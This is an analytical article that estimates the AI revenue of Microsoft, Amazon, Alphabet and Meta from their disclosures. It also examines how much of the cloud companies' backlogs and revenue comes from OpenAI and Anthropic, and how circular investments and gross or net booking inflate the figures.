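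Amazon's October earnings release gave no AI total among its main highlights and led its AI news with Bedrock's growth. On the call, Jassy called Bedrock the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS's history. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that he also said inference, which means running finished models rather than training them, accounted for "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue. If AI revenue was still at July's level of about $6.25 billion a quarter, inference brought in more than $3 billion.

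Amazon says customers spent 170% more on Bedrock in the first quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, and more in the second quarter than in all earlier quarters combined. If spending in the last quarter of 2025 is set at 100, it was 270 in the first quarter of 2026 and must have been above 370 in the second, which is growth of at least 37% in three months. These statements don't include a dollar figure. The closest is "multibillion-dollar", which implies a minimum of about $2 billion a year.

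### Alphabet's percentages and its TPU sales

Alphabet's figures have the same problem, because it publishes growth rates for products built on its generative AI models but not the revenue from those products. A product line whose revenue tripled might have grown from $100 million to $300 million or from $2 billion to $6 billion. High growth rates are also easiest to reach from a low base, so comparing Alphabet's rates with Microsoft's 123% doesn't show which company sells more AI.

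Many readers therefore use Google Cloud's total revenue instead, which rose by 103% in the third quarter to $30.7 billion. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a comparison of the quarter's results by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, points out that part of the increase came from the TPU systems that Alphabet now sells to other companies. It gives no amount for these sales, but their possible effect can be calculated.

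Google Cloud's revenue a year earlier was about $15.1 billion. If none of that came from TPU systems, every $1 billion of system sales in the latest quarter added about 6.6 percentage points to its growth. The rest of Google Cloud would have grown by 83% if system sales were $3 billion, and by 70% if they were $5 billion. System sales would have to be about $8.3 billion, more than a quarter of the segment's revenue, for the rest to have grown only as fast as Azure, at 48%. That seems unlikely for a new line of business, so Google Cloud was probably the fastest-growing of the three large clouds even without TPU systems.

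Hardware sales make the quarter a less reliable guide to future revenue, because a company that rents TPUs through the cloud pays every month, while one that buys a system pays once and may not order another for years. Multiplying the quarter's revenue by four gives a run rate of about $123 billion, which assumes that Alphabet will sell as many systems every quarter. TPU systems are built for AI, so nearly all the revenue from selling them is AI revenue under any sensible definition. If Alphabet published the amount, it would be one of the clearest AI sales figures from any of the four companies.

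### Meta's advertising

In October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that advertising through the company's fully automated AI tools had passed an annual run rate of $60 billion. That is about 29% of Meta's annualized revenue, based on third-quarter revenue of about $51 billion.

Meta's $60 billion is a different kind of figure from Microsoft's $37 billion. Copilot revenue would not exist without AI, whereas most businesses that use Meta's automated tools would have advertised on Facebook or Instagram anyway. If the tools led them to spend 5% more, AI added about $3 billion a year, and if they spent 20% more, it added $10 billion. Meta would have earned the rest of the $60 billion without the tools.

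Meta may eventually have more ordinary AI sales from its Muse AI, but management's October forecast implies that these are still small.

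## How analysts estimate the AI revenue that is not published

Analysts estimate a company's unpublished AI revenue from numbers it does publish, such as growth rates, seat counts or the size of its data centres. Each estimate also requires the analyst to assume at least one number, and the result often depends more on that assumption than on anything in the accounts.

### Growth points

From 2023, Microsoft told investors how many percentage points of Azure's growth came from AI services. AI added only a few points at first. Microsoft (2024) put the contribution at roughly 12 points for the quarter to September 2024, and its *Intelligent Cloud* pages for the next two quarters listed 13 and 16 points.

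| Quarter | Azure growth | Points from AI | Points from everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 33% | Roughly 12 | 21 |
| October to December 2024 | 31% | 13 | 18 |
| January to March 2025 | 33% | 16 | 17 |

The 16-point figure appears to be the last of its kind that Microsoft published. On Microsoft's October 2025 call, when Azure was growing by 40%, Amy Hood said only that revenue from Azure's AI services was "generally in line with expectations".

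To convert percentage points of Azure's growth into dollars, an analyst needs Azure's sales from a year earlier, because growth is measured against them. For years outsiders had to guess that figure. Azure's revenue was $101.94 billion in the year to June 2026, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* (2026). It had grown by about 41%, so revenue the year before was about $72 billion. The Next Web's *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure* (2026) gives $29.42 billion for the June 2026 quarter, up 42%, which means about $20.7 billion for the June 2025 quarter.

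If sales rose at a steady rate through the year to June 2025, they were about $18.8 billion in January to March 2025. That was 33% more than a year earlier, when they were about $14.1 billion. Sixteen points of that growth equal 16% of $14.1 billion, or about $2.3 billion.

That $2.3 billion is only the increase over the year. The $14.1 billion already included revenue from any AI services Azure was selling in early 2024. A service that earned $2 billion in both quarters would have contributed no percentage points to growth.

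For the December 2024 quarter, Microsoft also disclosed that its AI services had grown by 157%, so analysts can estimate their total revenue. Assuming steady growth as before, Azure's sales a year earlier were about $13.1 billion, so the 13 percentage points that AI added to Azure's growth were worth $1.7 billion. If that was a 157% increase, AI revenue was about $1.1 billion a year earlier and $2.8 billion in the December 2024 quarter, about 16% of Azure's sales.

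A later disclosure supports this result. At 157% a year, or about 27% a quarter, the annual run rate of Azure's AI services would have grown from $11 billion in December 2024 to $14 billion in March 2025. The run rate that Satya Nadella gave in April 2026 for all of Microsoft's AI implies about $16.6 billion for March 2025. Copilot and other AI products sold outside Azure could plausibly account for the difference of about $2.5 billion.

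The weak step in this estimate is its reliance on Microsoft's definition of an AI service. In October 2024, Nadella said that developers building AI applications on Azure were making more use of two Microsoft databases, Cosmos DB and SQL Hyperscale. Microsoft presumably counted those sales in the part of Azure's growth that it did not attribute to AI.

Microsoft has also changed what it counts as Azure. In September 2026 it removed GitHub's cloud services and Security Copilot, The Next Web reported. Hood had named GitHub Copilot in July as one reason that Azure did better than expected, but in October she named it as a reason that Microsoft 365's commercial cloud did. If Microsoft started publishing AI's contribution to Azure growth again, the new figure would not be comparable with the old 16 points.

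### Projecting growth without AI

When a company doesn't disclose how many percentage points of its cloud growth came from AI, an analyst can project how fast the business would have grown without AI and attribute the rest of the growth to AI. The result depends heavily on the projection.

Azure's revenue rose 48% to $33.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Bishop, 2026), an increase of $10.8 billion from a year earlier. The table divides this increase in two ways, in billions of dollars.

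| Assumed growth from ordinary services | Ordinary increase | AI increase |
|---|---|---|
| 17 points, as in early 2025 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| 24 points | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The 24 points are what would remain of Azure's 40% growth in autumn 2025 if AI had still been contributing 16 points. Hood's comments give some support for non-AI growth that high. She said that quarter's results beat expectations because of the core infrastructure business, "primarily from our largest customers", although one of those customers may have been OpenAI.

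Some reasonable-looking baselines produce much higher estimates for AI. Non-AI services' contribution fell from 21 points to 17 in two quarters. An analyst who extended that trend in spring 2025 would have expected those services to add only about 5 points by autumn 2026, and would now credit AI with $9.6 billion of the increase.

Ordinary growth isn't smooth. Hood said on the October call that engineers had found underused CPU capacity and sold it to customers during the quarter (*Microsoft Corporation*, 2026). Either baseline in the table would count those sales as AI revenue, whatever the customers used the processors for. Hood also said that Microsoft had earned more than it expected per token, the small piece of text that AI models process and customers usually pay by. Part of the AI increase therefore came from a higher price for the same work.

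Ordinary cloud services that customers buy because of AI are as hard to classify in estimates of AI revenue as in estimates of AI spending. Suppose a retailer builds an AI agent on AWS and pays $100 for the model and $40 for the database that the agent reads. The $40 counts as AI revenue if the baseline is what AWS would have earned without AI, but as ordinary revenue if the baseline is the growth of products that AWS does not label as AI, which include the database.

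The amounts could be large. Microsoft says its revenue from PostgreSQL, another database, rose 55% in the year to the June 2026 quarter. Over the same year, the number of PostgreSQL customers who also used Foundry rose 80%. Analysts could reasonably count the revenue growth as AI revenue or exclude it.

The projection is much more useful when the company has recently published a total. AWS's third-quarter sales rose 39%, or about $12.9 billion, to $46.0 billion. If ordinary services had grown by 17%, roughly AWS's overall growth rate in early 2025, AI would account for $7.3 billion of the increase. If they had grown by 27%, it would account for $4.0 billion.

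An analyst can instead start from Amazon's July run rate, which implies that AWS had about $6.25 billion of AI sales and $36.0 billion of non-AI sales in the second quarter. Non-AI sales had grown by about 6% from the first quarter, an annual rate of 27%. If they kept growing at that rate, AI sales were about $7.8 billion in the third quarter. If their growth slowed to 17% a year, AI sales were about $8.6 billion. The estimates differ by only $0.8 billion because the growth assumption covers three months instead of twelve.

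The same approach works less well for Azure because Microsoft's last AI total dates from April, and the approach becomes less reliable each quarter.

### Seats multiplied by price

Microsoft launched Microsoft 365 Copilot for businesses in 2023 at a list price of $30 per user per month. At that price, the 30 million paid seats it had by July 2026 would bring in $10.8 billion a year.

Actual Copilot revenue is probably a good deal lower than list prices imply, because large customers rarely pay them. On the July call alone, Nadella named NHS England (505,000 staff), EY (400,000), KPMG (more than 276,000), HSBC (200,000) and ten organisations that had each bought 60,000 seats or more. Together they account for about two million seats, or 7% of the total. EY bought the E7 package, in which Copilot has no separate price. Microsoft also sells a cheaper Copilot to smaller companies. At an average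 of $20 a month, 30 million seats would bring in $7.2 billion a year, and at $15, $5.4 billion.

The count of 30 million seats is also from the end of the quarter. Microsoft had about 20 million seats in April, so the average for the June quarter was about 25 million. At list price, those seats would have brought in $2.25 billion, compared with $2.7 billion if all 30 million had paid for the full quarter.

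Segment revenue gives a rough check on the price. Revenue in the segment that contained Copilot grew by 14% in the June quarter, to $37.8 billion, an increase of about $4.6 billion. At the $30 list price, Copilot's sales would equal nearly half of that increase. Some of the seats existed a year earlier, so not all of those sales would be growth. But the increase also includes growth from LinkedIn, business applications, higher prices for consumer subscriptions and a 6% rise in the number of ordinary Microsoft 365 business seats. This doesn't rule out an average price of $30, but it makes a lower one more likely.

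This calculation only works with paid seats. In October 2025, Microsoft announced 150 million monthly users across all its Copilots but, as Directions on Microsoft pointed out, published no sales figures for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Multiplying those users by $30 a month gives $54 billion a year, far more than the $37 billion that Microsoft claimed for its entire AI business six months later, so most of them can't have been paying anything like $30. Treating GitHub Copilot's 50 million users, announced in July 2026, as paid seats would be the same mistake.

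Multiplying seats by list price used to give an upper limit on Copilot revenue, but it now does so only for subscriptions. In July, Microsoft added usage charges to Cowork, a Copilot feature that carries out longer tasks. Millward reported in October that usage-based billing was about to become the default for eligible services under the smaller-business licence. A customer could pay $20 for a seat and another $50 for its agents' work. Nobody outside Microsoft knows how common that is.

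### Data-centre capacity multiplied by rent

An analyst can also estimate how much computing power a company has and what it could earn by renting it out. Microsoft added about one gigawatt of data-centre capacity in the June 2026 quarter. If each GPU takes two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a gigawatt can run 500,000 of them. Renting them out for 80% of the available hours at $3 per GPU per hour would bring in about $10.5 billion a year.

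Of those inputs, only the gigawatt figure comes from Microsoft. If the same GPUs were rented at $2 an hour for 60% of the hours, they would earn $5.3 billion. At $4 an hour for 90% of the hours, they would earn $15.8 billion.

Azure's revenue rose by about $3.8 billion between the June and September quarters, or $15 billion at an annual rate. The middle estimate would account for about 70% of that rise if AI customers had used the whole gigawatt throughout the September quarter.

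Probably not all of Microsoft's computing capacity earns AI revenue. Some of it runs ordinary servers. Microsoft also uses some for its own products and to train its own models, which earns nothing in Azure. In July, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, listed computing for research and development among the causes of rising operating expenses. An analyst who applies a market rent to all of this capacity will overstate AI revenue, possibly by a lot.

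The rental price is also hard to estimate. The price of renting one GPU for an afternoon is public, but OpenAI rents hundreds of thousands for several years at an undisclosed price per GPU that is almost certainly lower. In July, Hood pointed to prices in the spot market, where customers rent for short periods, as a sign that computing power was scarce. Analysts who use those prices to value long contracts signed earlier will get too high a figure.

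Estimates based on gigawatts alone can also be too low. Foundry's customers mostly pay for tokens rather than hours, so Microsoft earns more from the same GPU if its engineers make the models run faster. On the October 2025 call, Nadella said Microsoft planned to increase AI capacity by over 80% during the financial year. Its AI revenue run rate grew by 123% in the year to March 2026. The two periods only partly overlap, but if capacity did grow by 80% over the year to March, revenue per unit of capacity rose by about 24%, which a gigawatt-based estimate would have missed.

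Analysts can estimate the growth in AWS's AI revenue from the number of chips Amazon installs. At the pace Jassy gave in October, that is about 568,000 AI chips a quarter. If customers rented them 80% of the time, a quarter's chips would add about $6 billion in annual revenue at $1.50 an hour, or about $12 billion at $3 an hour. The projection from July's run rate suggests that AWS's annualized AI revenue rose by $6 billion to $9 billion between the second and third quarters. The two ranges overlap, which is mildly reassuring. But chips installed in September earn most of their revenue after the quarter ends, and some replace older chips.

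### Meta's advertising gains

Meta sells little AI directly, so an analyst has to estimate how much less advertising it would sell without its newest AI. The main evidence comes from experiments in which Meta shows some users advertisements chosen by a new model and others advertisements chosen by the old one, then compares the results.

On Meta's July 2025 earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg said a new AI recommendation model had increased advertising conversions by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants a user to take, such as buying a product or installing an app. Meta's advertising revenue was about $50 billion a quarter in autumn 2025. If the average gain was 4% and revenue rose in proportion, the gain would have been worth about $2 billion a quarter, or $8 billion a year.

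The assumption that revenue rises in proportion to conversions is doubtful. If $1,000 of ads brings in 104 customers instead of 100, an advertiser might raise its bids, because each customer is worth as much as before. It might also keep its budget at $1,000, in which case Meta earns nothing more. Over time, competition for ad space probably pushes bids up and gives Meta a good part of the gain, but an experiment lasting a few weeks would not measure that.

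Another problem with advertising experiments is that advertisers spend from a single budget on both groups of users. If the new model finds buyers more easily, spending shifts towards the users who have it and away from the others, which exaggerates the new model's advantage. Companies can avoid this by giving each group its own share of the budget. Zuckerberg gave the percentages without explaining the experiments' design, so investors could not tell how much of the gain would remain once every user had the new model.

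Adding up several such announcements makes the problem worse. Gains of 4% in each of four quarters would compound to 17% over the year, which would explain most of Meta's revenue growth in 2025 and leave little to come from new users, additional ads or a stronger economy. Some of the gains must therefore overlap or fade.

Meta's filings don't show how much AI adds to its advertising revenue. They give the change in the number of advertisements shown and in the average price of each. Suppose the number rose by 10% and the price by 8%, so that revenue rose by about 19%. Better ranking could have caused both changes by keeping people on the apps for longer and making each advertisement more effective. Meta could also have reported the same figures if it had put more advertisements on each page while retailers happened to have larger budgets. Only Meta can compare users who have the new models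 with users who don't, and it decides which results to announce.

The meaning of "without AI" matters even more for advertising than for cloud services. Meta has used machine learning to choose advertisements for well over a decade. The newest AI may add a few per cent to revenue compared with last year's model. But Meta would lose a very large part of its advertising business if it had no machine learning at all, so an analyst who chose that comparison could call most of Meta's revenue AI revenue.

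### How published estimates have held up

Two estimates of Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI from summer 2026 differ but can both be right, because they are shares of different totals. The Next Web reported that analysts at the investment bank Stifel attributed to OpenAI about half of Azure's growth in the year to June, which included growth from ordinary cloud services. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) gives OpenAI's share of all Microsoft's AI revenue.

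Corden's percentage is easy to reproduce. Microsoft's AI revenue came to about $34 billion in the year to June if it kept growing as fast as it had in the year to March. The $24.1 billion that Microsoft recorded from OpenAI is 70% of that. Using April's run rate of $37 billion instead gives 65%. Both calculations assume that Microsoft counts everything it receives from OpenAI as AI revenue.

Stifel's estimate is harder to test. Azure's revenue rose by about $29.6 billion in the year to June 2026, and half of that is $14.8 billion. For OpenAI to have added that much, Microsoft's revenue from it can't have been more than about $9.3 billion the year before. Bishop reported that Microsoft recorded $10 billion from OpenAI in the September 2026 quarter. As a rough check, if that revenue had been growing at a steady rate of about 24% a quarter, it would have totaled about $10.2 billion in the year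 to June 2025. OpenAI would then have added $13.9 billion, or 47% of Azure's growth. Stifel's figure looks about right on this evidence, although some of the money from OpenAI is a share of its sales, which may not all count as Azure revenue.

The table compares different methods' estimates of Microsoft's total AI revenue in the September 2026 quarter, in billions of dollars.

| Calculation | Estimate |
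|---|---|
| April's run rate, with growth continuing at 22% a quarter | 13.8 |
| OpenAI's $10 billion, if it was still 70% of the total | 14.3 |
| AI revenue a year earlier, plus Azure's AI increase from the two baselines | 11.6 to 13.1 |

The last estimate leaves out the growth of Copilot, so it should be somewhat higher. The agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all rely on the $37 billion that Microsoft announced in April. If Microsoft defined AI unusually widely or narrowly for that figure, the estimates would all be wrong in the same direction.

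The estimate of Amazon's 2026 AI revenue that Ed Zitron took from Barclays works out at around $31 billion, about a seventh of Amazon's planned spending, and may prove a little high. Based on Amazon's run rates and the projection for the third quarter, AWS had AI sales of about $18 billion in the first nine months. To reach $31 billion, it would need about $13 billion in the fourth quarter, at least 40% more than in the third. If sales rise by about as many dollars as they did in the third quarter, the year's total will be between $27 billion and $30 billion. Barclays may also have included AI sales that Amazon does not count.

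One of the clearest errors came from rounding. Microsoft had announced that Azure's revenue was over $75 billion in the year to June 2025 and over $100 billion in the year to June 2026. In September, Wallstreetcn used these figures to calculate growth of about 33%, but Microsoft had reported 41%. Both totals were minimums, and treating them as exact can easily understate growth by several percentage points, which is as much as some estimates of what AI adds to Azure's growth in a year.

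## How much of the revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. That is 7% to about 70% of Microsoft's business, depending on the total used for comparison. The table shows the share for four totals.

| Total for the year to June 2026 | Billions of dollars | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| All of Microsoft's revenue | 331 | 7% |
| Microsoft Cloud | 214 | 11% |
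| Azure | 102 | 24% |
| AI revenue (estimate) | 34 | About 70% |

The shares are accurate only if each total includes all of OpenAI's payments. The Azure share could be a few percentage points lower, because Microsoft may record its cut of OpenAI's sales outside Azure.

The $24.1 billion from OpenAI is consistent with Amy Hood's remark in July that nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue came from outside the frontier model companies. OpenAI alone accounts for 11.3% of the $214 billion, which leaves 88.7% for everyone else. Even if Hood rounded up from 88%, the frontier companies' total was only $25.7 billion, with $1.6 billion of it from Anthropic and the others. Such a small remainder is plausible, since the period in which Anthropic must buy a minimum amount from Microsoft began only in November 2026.

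OpenAI's share is also rising quickly. The $10 billion that Microsoft recorded from OpenAI in the September 2026 quarter equals 30% of Azure's revenue. If OpenAI's payments grew at the steady 24% a quarter used earlier to test Stifel's estimate, the share was about 19% a year before.

Hood's percentage depends on who pays Microsoft, regardless of whose model the customer uses. A bank that buys Copilot counts as an ordinary customer, even if an OpenAI model generates the answers. On the same call, Satya Nadella addressed Microsoft's dependence on other developers' models, saying that "every model is substitutable" in its system. He said that a small Microsoft model gave results comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks, at much lower cost. Microsoft's accounts don't include the information needed to check that claim.

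### Working out OpenAI's part of the backlog

Microsoft's backlog with commercial customers rose 84% to $678 billion in the year to June 2026, or 25% excluding OpenAI, Hood said. Those figures imply that OpenAI accounts for at least about $217 billion of the backlog.

1. The backlog a year earlier was 678 ÷ 1.84, or $368.5 billion.
2. Let *y* be OpenAI's part a year earlier and *x* its part now. Everything else grew by 25%, so 678 − *x* = 1.25 × (368.5 − *y*).
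3. Therefore *x* = 217.4 + 1.25*y*.

Since *y* cannot be negative, OpenAI accounted for at least $217 billion, or 32%, of the backlog. Because Hood's growth rates are rounded, that minimum could be anywhere from $214 billion to $221 billion. If OpenAI had $20 billion of contracts in the June 2025 backlog, it accounted for $242 billion a year later.

OpenAI would take more than five years to spend $217 billion at $10 billion a quarter. The average duration of Microsoft's whole backlog is 2.3 years, so either OpenAI's spending will keep rising steeply or its contracts run much longer than most.

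The 25% growth rate still includes Anthropic, which signed its contract with Microsoft in November 2025. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) puts the original commitment at $30 billion, and Anthropic's prospectus now gives at least $44.9 billion. If the June backlog included one of those amounts, the part from neither lab grew by about 17% using the lower amount or 13% using the higher one. Both rates are respectable for a company of Microsoft's size but far below 84%.

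Most of the new backlog is also more than a year away from becoming revenue. The part due within twelve months grew 37% over the year, to about $203 billion, while the part due later grew 112%. That works out to about $250 billion of extra backlog due after June 2027, roughly four fifths of the year's increase.

Amazon's position is similar. Sean puts the AWS backlog at roughly $578 billion at the end of September and calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment of $110 billion is about 19% of it. OpenAI has committed more than $100 billion, according to Andy Jassy's April letter, so the two labs together make up roughly 36% or more. AWS reported a backlog of $244 billion in February. If OpenAI's commitment also dates from this year, the two labs account for over 60% of the increase since then.

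Stephen Bersey of HSBC estimates that the two labs account for about half of the AI-related backlog across Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Axios noted that others cite higher percentages, and for Microsoft a higher figure looks right. OpenAI's minimum and Anthropic's $44.9 billion total $262 billion. If $250 billion of Microsoft's backlog is for Office and ordinary cloud services, the labs make up 61% of the rest. Their share would be half only if ordinary contracts were about $154 billion. That is hard to believe, because the entire backlog was $368.5 billion a year earlier, before OpenAI's largest contracts.

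A stronger claim appeared in May, when a US news outlet reported that the two labs accounted for more than half of the roughly $2 trillion backlog at the big cloud companies. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Idaho Business Review's *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026). The known minimums give the labs shares of 39% at Microsoft and 36% at Amazon, so for the report to be right, their share at the other cloud companies would have to be well over half. That is possible, particularly at Oracle, but the Microsoft and Amazon figures do not establish it.

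### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's own filings now show its side of these contracts with the cloud companies. On October 26, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC, which companies must do before they first sell shares to the public. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, added unaudited third-quarter results. It also raised the minimum commitment to Google from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

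The table compares each contract's minimum, divided evenly across its quarters, with the supplier's cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per quarter | Share of cloud revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | 4.1 | 13% of Google Cloud |
| Amazon | 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | 2.8 | 6% of AWS |
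| Microsoft | 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | 1.7 | 5% of Azure |

Anthropic's payments probably do not follow these averages. Its compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $17.0 billion. Capacity rented under short-term commitments made up $5.0 billion of that cost. The other $4.9 billion is less than the combined Google and Amazon averages of $6.9 billion, so either the contracts start small and grow, or some of the short-term capacity came from Google and Amazon.

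The cost figure also limits how much of the clouds' revenue could have come from Anthropic. If Anthropic had paid the whole $9.9 billion to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that would have been 9% of the combined revenue of AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, which was about $110 billion. Without the short-term capacity, the share would be about 4%. The true share is probably between the two, because Anthropic also rents from others.

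One of those others, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, could soon receive more from Anthropic than all three cloud companies together. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, under which Anthropic's spending with SpaceXAI would reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, compared with an average of $34 billion for the three cloud minimums. But either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic's growth slowed, it could drop SpaceXAI long before it could leave Amazon, so the cloud companies' contracts are safer than Anthropic's total bill would suggest.

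Anthropic's total commitments need careful handling for the same reason. The November 2 amendment put purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amendment on November 10 raised them to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September. Less than a third of the total is for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic also expects to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of further capacity on Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031, but it leaves this out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on delivery and price.

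In May, press reports had valued Anthropic's deal with Google at $200 billion over five years, much more than the figure in the prospectus. Zinner does not call the prospectus a correction, because the two figures may cover different agreements. The TPU purchases would bring the total to between $246 billion and $271 billion, so the reported $200 billion may have combined the binding minimum with purchases that Anthropic only expects to make.

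### What OpenAI's accounts and Microsoft's accounts reveal together

OpenAI is still private and publishes no accounts, but Ed Zitron and the *Financial Times* have reported on its leaked accounts for 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, uses them as a guide to the finances of a frontier lab. OpenAI's costs for the year were $34 billion, and it paid close to half of that to Microsoft. Payments to Microsoft made up about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is the cost of providing its products rather than developing new ones.

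Close to half of $34 billion is about $16 billion or $17 billion. For comparison, working back from $10 billion in Microsoft's September 2026 quarter, assuming growth of 24% a quarter, gives $15.6 billion for calendar 2025. The first figure comes from a leak at the customer and the second from Microsoft's published results plus the growth assumption, so their close agreement supports both the leaked accounts and the assumption.

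Outsiders could also once estimate OpenAI's losses from Microsoft's accounts. Microsoft uses the equity method for its stake, so it includes its share of OpenAI's profit or loss in its own. In October 2025 it reported that OpenAI had reduced its net income for the quarter by $3.1 billion. With a stake of about 27%, that suggested OpenAI had lost around $11.5 billion in three months. This estimate is rough. The $3.1 billion was after tax, so using it understates OpenAI's loss before tax, but Microsoft's stake was larger before OpenAI reorganised that month, so using 27% overstates the loss.

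The same calculation did not work a quarter later. Microsoft reported a gain of $7.6 billion from OpenAI, largely because the reorganisation had changed the value of its holding. Dividing that gain by 27% would wrongly imply that OpenAI had made a profit of about $28 billion.

Since Microsoft began disclosing its revenue from OpenAI, outsiders have learned more about OpenAI's payments to Microsoft but less about its losses. By July 2026, Hood was giving earnings on the call "adjusted for the impact from our investment in OpenAI" without stating the size of that impact. Readers can still find the total in the accompanying release, which reconciles the adjusted figures with the official ones. But under the equity method, an investor can also record a gain when the company it part-owns sells new shares at a high price. The total may therefore combine OpenAI's losses with such gains, and dividing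 it by Microsoft's stake gives OpenAI's loss only in quarters without them.

### One payment in several companies' revenue

A customer's payment for an AI model often passes through two companies, and both may record revenue from it. Suppose an insurer pays $100 to use a lab's model through a cloud company's marketplace. The cloud company keeps $20, and the lab spends $40 on computing from the same company.

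| Revenue recorded | Lab counts as the seller | Cloud company counts as the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud company, from the sale | $20 | $100 |
| Cloud company, from the lab's computing | $40 | $40 |
| Sum of all revenue | $160 | $220 |

Either way, the insurer spent $100 and the lab has $40 left after paying the cloud company. None of this is improper, since a baker's sales also include the price of flour that the miller has already counted. But adding the revenues together overstates the size of the AI market. Anyone who adds Anthropic's $17.0 billion for the third quarter to the cloud companies' AI sales counts up to $9.9 billion of Anthropic's computing bill twice, along with the cloud companies' share of its sales.

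Anthropic treats itself as the seller when customers buy its models through a cloud provider, so it records the full price as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, the accounting professor Francine McKenna says the choice depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. Two companies with the same business can record sales differently, and neither is necessarily wrong.

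A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net booking would lower its revenue by about 6% to 10%. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then over $65 billion and OpenAI's over $40 billion, so the difference in booking method accounted for only $4 billion to $6.5 billion of a $25 billion gap.

Marketplaces run by cloud companies brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). If the cloud companies' cut equals 6% to 10% of Anthropic's total revenue and comes only from those marketplace sales, they keep between 12% and 21% of the price. On first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, their cut would be $1.0 billion to $1.6 billion, on top of what they earned from renting computers to Anthropic.

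The choice between gross and net booking could matter much more for the cloud companies. Anthropic books the full price when a customer uses Claude on Bedrock, which suggests that Amazon records only its cut. Amazon's statements about Bedrock describe how much customers spend, which may be several times the revenue Amazon records on models made by others. Growth in Bedrock spending may therefore differ from growth in Amazon's AI revenue, especially if customers are switching between Amazon's own models and Anthropic's.

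The same money can pass between these companies more than once, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or to put into their products. For example, when Microsoft sells a Copilot subscription, it may pay some of the price to Anthropic for answering questions, and Anthropic may then spend part of that renting computers from Microsoft.

### Suppliers that are also shareholders

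Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic while selling it computing power. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon, and Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later.

A supplier that invests in its own customer can make its results look better for a while. Suppose Larkfield buys $1 billion of shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends the $1 billion on Larkfield's cloud. Larkfield ends up with the shares and the same cash as before, less the cost of running the machines, but its revenue is $1 billion higher. Its free cash flow also looks better, because the lab's payments count as cash from operations, while the share purchase counts as an investment, which free cash flow excludes. An investor who looked only at revenue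 and free cash flow would not see that Larkfield had funded the growth.

The table compares the money that suppliers have put into Anthropic with what Anthropic must spend with them, in billions of dollars.

| Supplier | Invested | Further funding agreed | Minimum purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 18 | Up to 15 | 110.0 |
| Google | 10, under the March 2026 agreement alone | Up to 20 | 121.3 |
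| Microsoft | Up to 5 | None known | 44.9 |

The $33 billion invested equals about 12% of the minimum purchases, and all the further funding would raise that to about 25%, so most of the money for these contracts must come from elsewhere. The share can be much higher in a single year. Amazon bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as the $11 billion that Anthropic must spend on AWS in an average year.

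The terms of Amazon's and Google's funding tie them to Anthropic more closely than the totals do. Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. Google can withhold some of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose that money when it needs it most. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic. These were supposed to convert into shares, but that would have taken Amazon above its 12% ownership limit. Amazon may choose to recover the loans by withholding money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements, so no cash would change hands.

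Chip companies also help finance Anthropic. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and will lend it up to $42 billion towards the rent, with the interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). When Anthropic went public in November, companies in the AI chip supply chain agreed to buy another $26 billion of its shares (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

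### How the stakes change reported profit

The cloud companies' profits also include gains on their investments in the labs, which are separate from computing sales. In the June 2026 quarter, Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic stake in other income, which is reported below operating profit. Adjusted for OpenAI, other income was $2.8 billion and would have been a $0.4 billion loss without the Anthropic gain. Amazon reported an increase of $12.3 billion in a single quarter and, as quoted by capefearadvisors, attributed it "primarily" to its preferred stock in Anthropic.

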